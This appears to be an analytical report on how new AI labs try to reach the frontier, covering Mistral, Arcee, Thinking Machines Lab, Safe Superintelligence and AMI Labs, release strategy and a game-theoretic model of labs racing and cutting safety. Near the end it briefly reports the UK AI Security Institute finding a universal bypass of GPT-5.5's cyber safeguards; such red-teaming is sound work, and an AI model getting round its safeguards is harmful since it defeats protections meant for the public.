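Several of Anthropic's founders had also worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they already had experience that most new teams would have to gain through failed experiments or by paying high salaries to people who have it.

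A new lab that sells coding tools now also has to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have better models and can afford to cut prices. It could still find customers who want something the leaders don't offer, or who only need last year's capability at a low price.

Investors may be more willing to fund young labs. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. That return could persuade other suppliers to invest in a young lab, although Amazon and Google themselves need another lab less now that they sell Claude.

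To repeat Anthropic's growth, a new lab would probably need a different market and much more money before its first sale. Mistral, Arcee and Thinking Machines Lab hope to find that market among customers who want open-weight models.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and released their first model that September. The table lists some of the main steps since then. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process each token.

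| Release | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 123 billion |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion |

Mistral's largest model grew about 140-fold in total parameters over three years, but the computation for each token grew much less. That computation depends on the active parameters, which grew only sevenfold from the first model to the latest and are now well below their 2024 level.

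Large 4 was also a small project by the leaders' standards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral trained it on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France. Colossus 2 has almost a hundred times as much power. If Mistral's cluster had as many chips per megawatt as Colossus 1, it would hold about 7,000 chips, or 7% of the 100,000 in the Grok 4 example.

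Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. According to the company, this training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. The new score matched that of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, but was below the 60.9% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

The preview scored 38 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index and 25 on version 5, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated summary of an article by the French site ActuIA. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both, so the gap widened from 20 points to 33 when the tests changed. The finished model may do better than the preview.

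Mistral's models appeal to companies and governments that don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers. Its partners include Airbus, BMW and the chip-equipment maker ASML, and ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* puts its customer base at more than 125 large organisations in 20 countries. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models for nearly three weeks. This gave Mistral a strong sales argument, because nobody can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

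Mistral still relies on investors for its larger steps. It raised roughly €2.8 billion in its first few rounds, including €1.3 billion from ASML for an 11% stake. In September 2026, Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion including the new money. Mistral also borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to one in Sweden, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026), whose title is in Singapore dollars.

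If Mistral spent the €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in one year and split it as in the earlier budget, $200–500 million would go to final training runs, which is less than the simple estimate for Grok 4. Mensch told the Financial Times that the money would give Mistral about as much compute as the Chinese labs have. That would be a big improvement for Mistral, but most of those labs also follow the leaders.

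### Arcee

Arcee AI, a start-up in San Francisco, trained a large model for much less. Mark McQuade founded the company in 2023, and it first adapted other companies' models for customers. It then trained its own Trinity family, starting with models of 6 billion and 26 billion parameters in late 2025. Trinity Large followed in January 2026, with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

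Arcee says its whole 2025 line-up, including Trinity Large, cost about $20 million. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports that this covers salaries, compute, data, infrastructure and operations. It is therefore much more complete than DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure.

Arcee kept the cost down by using little compute. It trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND, counting only active parameters. That is less than half the estimate for DeepSeek's V3 and about 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that compute would cost about $2 million, though Arcee probably paid more.

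The project was small, but it was a very large risk for Arcee. The company had $30 million in the bank when it decided to train its own models, and it spent 65–70% of its capital on them. If Trinity had failed, Arcee would have had about $10 million left, too little to try again. In the worked example, by contrast, the first step used a tenth of the lab's money, and the lab was free to stop afterward.

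The models did well enough to attract more money. In September 2026, Arcee raised at least $150 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to a source who spoke to Fortune. If Arcee spent that in a year and divided it as in the earlier budget, about $9–21 million would go to final training runs. McQuade says Arcee aims to catch up with Chinese open-weight models, in particular Z.ai's GLM Flash. It may do well at that, but its steps are far too small to bring it near the overall frontier soon.

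### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab started with much more money. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. The round valued the lab at $12 billion, according to the Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

Its first product, launched in October 2025, was Tinker, a service for adapting existing open-weight models. Tinker let the lab sell its expertise in training models before it had one of its own. Customers also tested parts of the training system the lab would need later.

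Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that it has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and that the lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Pre-training would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1/45 of the estimate for Grok 4. Under the usual assumptions, that would cost about $18 million, less than 1% of the $2 billion. Reinforcement learning and experiments would add a good deal to that cost, but Inkling was still a cautious first step for a lab with so much cash.

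The lab saved some work by using Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 to help generate early post-training data. It says its next large model won't need such outside help. The lab acknowledges that Inkling isn't the strongest model available. It earns money when customers adapt and run the model through Tinker, so ease of customisation matters more to it than a top ranking.

Thinking Machines' second large release of the year was much better. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026 with 594 billion parameters and 17 billion active, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the company. The best open-weight models scored about 32 when version 5 launched, judging by Le Fil IA's figures. Thinking Machines therefore came close to them in less than two years, but it was still 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

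Meanwhile, the lab lost many of the people who were supposed to build its models. Mint reports that co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and that two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026. Other senior engineers left later that year. The lab recovered enough to release Inkling, and had about 200 employees when the model came out.

Thinking Machines Lab took about a year to raise its next round. In late 2025, it wanted up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. By September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that it was discussing at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. On 9 November, *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), citing Business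 Insider, described a $5 billion round at $40 billion as close to completion.

The lab also plans a much larger step, having agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy a gigawatt of computing capacity, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in September. At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power and $40,000 a chip, the hardware would cost very roughly $29 billion, about four times the $7 billion the lab would have raised including the new round. It would therefore need leases or supplier finance. If it builds the whole gigawatt before its revenue catches up, its strategy will look much more like xAI's.

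### When steps work

A lab that grows in steps needs customers who will pay for a model that isn't yet the best. Mistral and Thinking Machines found such customers by offering control and customisation. Anthropic found customers whose spending rose as its models improved, which is much more useful for reaching the frontier. If customers mainly want a model that nobody can switch off, their payments keep the lab in business, but the lab learns little from them about whether its methods would work at a larger scale.

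The lab also has to reuse what it learns. Its cluster software, filtered data and training environments can all serve the next model. For example, The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small came within one point of Inkling on the Artificial Analysis index with less than a third of the active parameters. A lab that can make this kind of efficiency gain gets more from its next large run, provided the gain holds at larger scale.

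Finally, the lab's compute has to grow faster than the leaders' if it wants to catch up. Under the earlier lag formula, a lab that increases its compute 4.6-fold a year, as fast as the largest run, stays the same number of months behind. If its compute grows only g-fold a year, its lag increases each year by

extra lag in years = ln(4.6/g) / ln(4.6 × r)

where r is again the annual fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. Suppose a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and doubles it every year. If r is 6, the lab starts about 8 months behind and loses another 3 months each year. After two years, it is about 14 months behind, even though it has four times the compute and a much better model than before.

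Anthropic avoided this because its revenue grew much faster than the cost of frontier training, which let it keep increasing its compute. A lab whose sales only double each year would need investors to pay for the difference, and they may refuse once they see it falling further behind.

### Comparison with the scale-first labs

The table also includes the two scale-first start-ups from the previous section. The capital figures measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of how much money each lab had.

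| Lab | Strategy | Capital | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stepwise | $141 billion raised by mid-2026, about $10 billion of it used | 3 years to first place | First again in late 2026 |
| Mistral | Stepwise | Nearly €6 billion raised, plus debt | 3½ years so far | Large 4 preview scored 25 when the leader had 58 |
| Arcee | Stepwise | $30 million before training, at least $150 million since | 3 years so far | Large open-weight model, not near the frontier |
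| Thinking Machines Lab | Stepwise so far | $2 billion, with $5 billion more under negotiation | 21 months so far | Inkling 2 Small scored 31 when the leader had 58 |
| xAI | Scale-first | About $27.6 billion needed from 2024 to March 2026 | 2 years to first place | Led for about a month, then fell behind |
| Inflection AI | Scale-first | $1.3 billion in its main round | 2 years | Close to GPT-4 in its own tests, then lost most of its staff |

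One of the four stepwise labs and one of the two scale-first labs reached first place. This is far too little evidence to say which strategy works better. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 81% for stepwise labs and from about 1% to 99% for scale-first labs.

The labs also differ in ways other than strategy. Anthropic started two years before xAI, when a frontier training run cost far less. Arcee isn't trying to beat the leaders, so its low position doesn't mean it failed. Mistral and Thinking Machines are still growing, and either one's position could change greatly after its next large model.

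How well this strategy appears to work also depends on which companies are considered. DeepSeek grew in steps and came much closer to the frontier than Arcee, but a hedge fund paid for its early work, so it is weak evidence about growth funded by product revenue. Character.AI makes the strategy look worse. It started in 2021, like Anthropic, and millions of people used the chatbots it built on its own models. But in August 2024, its founders returned to Google, which licensed its technology, and the company began to rely more on other developers' models.

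## Doing research first and releasing little or nothing

A research-first lab spends its money on finding a new method and puts off both acquiring a frontier-sized cluster and releasing a product. If the next big advance needs a new method, a lab that copies the leaders pays for huge training runs and gets a slightly worse version of what they already sell. Selling products would also take chips and staff away from research.

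Investors have backed this idea generously. The Economist counted 29 new labs that had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% of the labs had a commercial offering, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the best-known research-first lab. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an "age of research". He said the first ran from about 2012 to 2020, and that companies then spent five years putting more compute and data into a recipe they already knew. They liked this because it was a low-risk investment, whereas research might not produce a good idea.

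Sutskever thinks labs are running short of text to train models on, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The leading labs' steady gains since then fit that clarification, but they don't show that current methods are near a limit.

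Sutskever thinks the missing part is generalisation, the ability to apply what you have learned to new situations. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks current models are like the first student, which would explain why a model with excellent test scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

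He also argues that there are now more companies than ideas. He concedes that when every lab uses the same method, compute becomes one of the main differences between them. A small lab using that method will probably lose, so it has good reason to try a different one.

### How much of a rival's spending reaches research

SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, much less than its largest rivals. Sutskever told Patel that the gap in compute for research was much smaller, because rivals use much of their compute for inference and devote much of their research to product features. Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. Sutskever replied that his rivals split their research compute among many projects.

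Anthropic's accounts partly support the point about inference. In the first half of 2025, serving paying customers and free users accounted for up to 49% of its compute spending. A year later, that share had fallen to about a third, because spending on training, research and internal use had grown fivefold. Inference therefore explains less of the difference now than when Sutskever spoke.

His point about many projects is more persuasive. If SSI spread its $3 billion over three years and, with so few staff to pay, spent 80% of it on compute, it would spend $800 million a year on compute. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute, excluding final training runs. If OpenAI had divided that equally among six or more lines of research, SSI would have spent more on its one idea than OpenAI spent on any of them. But the shares were probably unequal, and OpenAI's largest project may well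 have had more compute than all of SSI.

### Safe Superintelligence from 2024 to 2026

SSI launched in June 2024 (Hetzner, 2024). Sutskever founded it with Daniel Levy, who had worked with him at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. On its website, SSI promises one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual work. It also promises to avoid product cycles and to insulate its research from short-term commercial pressure.

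SSI's website doesn't explain how the company will earn money. When Patel asked, Sutskever said that SSI was focusing on research and that the answer would reveal itself.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although the company had no product, published papers or revenue.

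In June 2025, Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI. Sutskever refused, Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Patel asked why a co-founder would leave a lab that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta's offer had let Gross quickly turn much of his stake into cash, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. Gross's background was in investing and management, so SSI probably lost less technical knowledge than it would have if a leading researcher had left.

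The next large investment came from Nvidia. On 27 July 2026, the two companies announced that access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude" (SSI and NVIDIA, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*, 2026). Sutskever said the lab now had research "worthy of scaling up". The announcement gives neither the amount invested nor a deadline. Bloomberg put the investment at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI expects the tenfold increase within 12 months.

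Until then, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Nvidia thus won a customer from a competitor, and it will probably get some of its money back through chip sales. The most encouraging line in the announcement is that Nvidia invested after getting rare access to SSI's research. Nvidia's engineers are well qualified to judge that research, but winning SSI's chip business gave the company reason to invest even if they were only mildly impressed.

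### The release that didn't happen

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the lab planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz posted that he had access to a new model, which he didn't name but called the year's most important release. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that people online combined such clues and concluded that the model was SSI's. It also notes that Casado's firm is an SSI investor.

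Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also speculated that SSI's model would update its parameters while reading, an ability researchers call continual learning. Current models hold new information only temporarily, in the text of a conversation, without changing their parameters. SSI confirmed none of this, August passed without a release, and no report of one had appeared by early December.

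In August, FutureSearch gave a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026. It has since cut that to 8%, and it gives a 42% chance that the lab will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. The 42% may be slightly low, because FutureSearch cites the Patel interview as a recent sign that Sutskever is softening but dates it to July 2026, eight months after it took place.

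### AMI Labs and world models

AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's start-up, is focusing on world models, which predict how a situation will change when someone acts in it. LeCun has argued for years that predicting text can't teach a machine enough about the physical world.

A model that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as where each shard of a dropped glass will land. LeCun's method predicts a summary of the scene instead. In simplified form, training reduces

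loss = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

where x is the scene before an action a, and y is the scene after it. E is a network that turns a scene into a list of numbers, and P is a second network that predicts the later list from the earlier one. The model can then plan by trying out many actions in P and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

The model can minimize this loss without learning anything, because if E produces the same numbers for every scene, P can predict them perfectly. Much of the research on these models has gone into preventing this.

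The best public evidence comes from V-JEPA 2, a model LeCun worked on at Meta, which published it in June 2025. The team trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Using the model, robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories could pick up and place objects they hadn't seen before, with reported success rates of 65–80%. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said when the company launched that it would publish papers and make much of its code open source, so outsiders should be able to follow its progress far better than SSI's.

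Before it scales up, AMI Labs needs to show that its method beats an ordinary video or language model given the same data and compute, and that the advantage lasts over long tasks. A robot that succeeds at 80% of single movements would finish ten in a row only about 11% of the time. AMI Labs would also have to show that world models help with writing, coding and other office work. If they don't, the company could build a good robotics business without having a frontier model in the sense used here.

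### Flapping Airplanes and learning from less data

Flapping Airplanes wants models to learn from far less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much a lab would gain by learning more from each token. If a new method made each token as useful as 1,000 ordinary ones, the lab could use the same compute as Chinchilla to train a model 32 times as large on one thirty-second of the text.

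1. With 32 times the parameters, the loss from limited model size falls from 0.078 to 0.023.
2. The smaller text counts as 32 times the original, because 1,000 / 32 is about 32, so the loss from limited data also falls to 0.023.
3. Together they come to 0.046, the same as for an ordinary training run with 1,000 times the compute.

At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, the lab would pay a little under $1 million for the run instead of about $950 million. This is a best case, because the larger model would cost 32 times as much per token to run and the formula may not hold for a very different method. The method might also need much more arithmetic per token, for example by going over the same text hundreds of times, which would use up much of the saving.

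Flapping Airplanes should first show that its method beats training repeatedly on the same text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. The lab should then show that its advantage survives in larger models. The public BabyLM competition already tests models trained on 100 million words or fewer, so the lab could demonstrate an early result cheaply and without revealing its method. Its founders' best-known public work includes Ben Spector's software for making AI programs run faster on chips, which is useful for running experiments but isn't evidence that they can make models learn from less data.

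### Choosing ideas with small experiments

Sutskever uses past research to argue that a lab doesn't need the largest cluster to prove an idea. He and two colleagues trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's chips. His estimate is roughly right, since 64 of Nvidia's P100 chips from that period have about the same peak speed as 1.4 H100s.

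Patel countered that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would know which of, say, 50 ideas was the next transformer without a frontier lab's compute. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else that its approach was correct.

A lab has to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tests to find out which idea works. Suppose one of the 50 ideas works at full scale, each test is right 80% of the time, and each round of tests costs ten times as much per idea as the last.

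| Round | Cost per idea | Ideas tested, on average | Total cost | Share of passing ideas that really work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1 million | 50 | $50 million | 8% |
| Medium | $10 million | 10.6 | $106 million | 25% |
| Large | $100 million | 2.6 | $260 million | 57% |

More than nine in ten ideas that look promising after the small round are still wrong. The whole search costs about $416 million, which SSI could have afforded before Nvidia's investment. This supports Sutskever's claim that the lab had enough compute to convince itself. But the good idea has only a 51% chance of passing all three rounds.

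The example also assumes that the errors in each test are independent of those in the others. If an idea's advantage appears only at large scale, as much of the transformer's did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the first round of tests will often eliminate it, and the lab will never learn that it rejected a good idea.

### Secrecy, investors and staff

Outsiders can't tell whether a secretive lab is close to a breakthrough or stuck. SSI's investors know more, but they profit when other people believe in the company, so their enthusiasm in August was poor evidence of its progress. Globes reports that some of them have been pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

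A lab has a commercial reason for secrecy, since rivals can copy a published idea, but Sutskever told Patel only that circumstances made it hard to discuss his ideas about generalisation in detail. A lab could show progress without revealing its method by letting independent testers measure its model under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the scores. SSI hasn't done this publicly.

Secrecy is also hard on staff. Researchers who publish nothing for two years have little to show their next employer, and their shares are worth a lot only on paper. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion when it had about 50 employees, or $640 million per employee, so even a few departures could be very expensive. Still, having products didn't stop people from leaving xAI or Thinking Machines Lab. SSI seems to have kept most of its team so far, perhaps because the people who join such a lab want to be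 free of product deadlines.

### From a good idea to a large cluster

Sutskever accepts that building the best system takes far more compute than proving an idea, and the Nvidia agreement is meant to increase SSI's compute tenfold. But the compute used in the largest training run grows about 4.6-fold a year, so if SSI gets its new chips within 12 months, its compute relative to the leaders' will only slightly more than double.

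If SSI spent all of Nvidia's reported $5 billion in one year and divided it as in the earlier budget, about $290–680 million would go to final training runs. At the slower of the two growth rates estimated earlier, the cost of a frontier training run would rise from $800 million in July 2025 to about $4.6 billion in July 2027. To match that run, SSI's method would have to be roughly 7 to 16 times as efficient as the leaders'. That would be a large gain, though some past advances have been larger. FutureSearch expects SSI to have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, less than a third of what Colossus 2 had in September 2026, and to reach a frontier-class model only around April 2031. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years.

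The lab may also have little time to profit from a success. Sutskever expects a breakthrough product to show competitors that something different is possible, even if they can't see how it works. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. To recover $8 billion during a four-month lead, SSI would need sales of about $2.4 billion a month at Anthropic's gross margin of 85%. A lab without salespeople, customer support or spare chips for inference would find that almost impossible.

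It could instead sell itself or license the method to a company that already has those things. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, when the London lab had impressive research and no significant product. SSI seems to have had this option too. Meta approached it in 2025, and Sutskever declined.

### OpenAI's years without products

The most encouraging precedent is OpenAI, which started in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and didn't sell access to a model until June 2020. In between, its researchers worked on robots, video games and language. The language work didn't clearly look the most promising at first, and customers in 2017 probably wouldn't have asked for it, but it led to GPT-3 and later ChatGPT.

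But research was far cheaper then. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a hundredth of the simple estimate for Grok 4's training run. GPT-3 cost only about $2.1 million to train. OpenAI could explore for years and still afford a frontier training run when it found something worth scaling.

OpenAI also published most of its early work, so donors and recruits could see what they were supporting. Its main success combined research with scaling, because the transformer came from Google and OpenAI's great contribution was to show how capable larger versions could become. Once scaling became expensive, the non-profit set up a for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft, and began releasing products within a year.

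### What a lab gives up without a product

Products take up researchers' time as well as chips, because researchers have to fix whatever large customers complain about. Sutskever calls the market a "rat race" that forces labs into difficult trade-offs. A lab of 50 people that releases little or nothing can spend a year on an idea that would make its current model worse before making the next one better.

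In return for that freedom, the lab gives up revenue and a good source of information. Anthropic's sales of coding tools showed investors there was demand and showed researchers where the model failed. SpaceX wanted Cursor partly for the same kind of information. A lab without users has to invent its own tests, and Sutskever himself warns that researchers who train towards tests can end up with models that do well on little else.

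His plans have also shifted somewhat towards releasing something. When asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He said it might change course because the research could take too long and because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence, he said, it would release its system gradually.

Ilya Sutskever imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Such a system can learn a job only if someone gives it one, so SSI would need customers, or at least partners, before its product was finished.

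## Whether to release gradually or all at once

A lab that develops its model in private, as Safe Superintelligence does, must still eventually decide whether to release it gradually or all at once. Revenue is one reason to release early, but whether early release also makes AI safer is a separate question.

### The case for small steps

OpenAI tried gradual release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019 and had trained in four sizes. It worried that people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

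During the nine months, OpenAI's staff looked for signs of misuse on forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. Researchers at four outside institutions studied how readers respond to machine-written propaganda, how extremists might use the model, how biased it was and how well software could detect its text. In May, OpenAI published sample outputs from all four versions so that others could build detectors before the largest came out.

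Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misuse, mostly from people who didn't understand the technology, but very few explicit plans. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe governments or skilled criminals. They found that people still had to supervise the model closely to get consistently convincing messages, so GPT-2 may have done little harm only because it was weak. Students at two universities built their own copies, and one group published theirs. OpenAI concluded that holding back the largest version wouldn't stop a determined group.

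OpenAI later called its handling of GPT-2 "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the staged release was already an example of learning step by step. He has a good point. OpenAI learned that GPT-2 was harmless partly by waiting, so the model's harmlessness doesn't show that waiting was a mistake.

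OpenAI made the fullest case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so developers can't plan for safety from theory alone. If they release weaker systems first, they can find mistakes while these are still easy to correct. People and governments also get time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write rules. OpenAI wanted to avoid a situation in which the world has only one chance to get AGI right. Its later *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the same argument and describes safety as a science that needs real-world tests.

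The best ECI score has recently risen by about 14.5 points a year, so a leader that releases every quarter improves on its last model by less than 4 points. If it released nothing for two years, its next model would be about 29 points better, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro. On the FrontierMath curve used earlier, a quarterly step takes a model from 50% to about 77%, while a 29-point jump takes it from 1% to 99%.

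The public would face that jump only if the silent lab were well ahead of everyone else. If other labs keep releasing models and the silent lab has only kept up with them, its first model will not surprise people. The argument for small steps is therefore weak for a follower such as Mistral, but strong for a research-first lab that discovers a much better method.

Gradual release also makes it harder to decide when to stop, because each model is only slightly better than the last and no single release stands out as the one to withhold. A lab that never decides in advance which abilities would make it stop could make its models much more capable without seriously discussing whether to continue.

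### The case for holding back

A release shows rivals what is possible, as OpenAI's o1 did, and pushes them to respond. In its 2023 text, OpenAI listed accelerating an unsafe race among the reasons it might change its plans for continuous release.

Rivals can also distill a released model by training on its outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The lag formula from earlier gives almost the same lead if r is 3. But by public release dates, Chinese models are only six or seven months behind. According to the estimate, distillation accounts for most of the difference.

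According to the article, if American labs kept each model private for another six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. This is plausible but rough, because there is little direct evidence on how much distillation helps. The delay would also hurt any law-abiding newcomer that learns from the leaders' products, wherever it is based.

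A lab may be able to release its model and still make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. Anthropic's early estimate, according to ChinaTalk, is that its measures reduced the data available to distillers by 90–99%. But a customer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, which are useful training material.

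Early release can also put faulty safeguards into use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert work to find a universal way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Learning from use works well for mistakes that a lab can correct afterwards, but badly if the first person to find a flaw uses it to cause a disaster.

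A lab can release a model first to users it trusts, but this protects the public only while the lab controls the weights. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Finally, a lab gets used to the income. Anthropic depends on frequent new versions for most of its sales and faces enormous compute bills, so skipping two or three releases would be very expensive. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's promises of later caution to an oil company's promise to act on climate change once it becomes a real threat. OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, so the promises weren't empty, but the pauses lasted only weeks.

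### A model of a race between labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of why competing labs might neglect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

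Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. One team then considers reducing its safety level by a tiny amount d.

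1. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains d × se/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by d. This costs it d/n.

The team keeps reducing its safety until the gain and the cost are equal, at

s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A larger μ raises it, because skill then matters more to the outcome than cutting corners does.

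Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
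| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds risk because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking chances. In a model where capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

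Both patterns have exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team with no need to take risks. If skill and enmity both matter little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

The model doesn't include releases, but a release shows rivals how capable a lab is. If no lab released anything, each would still know its own capability, so the race would move from the bottom row of the table to the middle row. With five teams and an enmity of 1, that lowers the risk by about half a percentage point, while adding a sixth team raises it by almost five points. By this reasoning, a new lab affects the risk much more by joining the race than by publishing its results.

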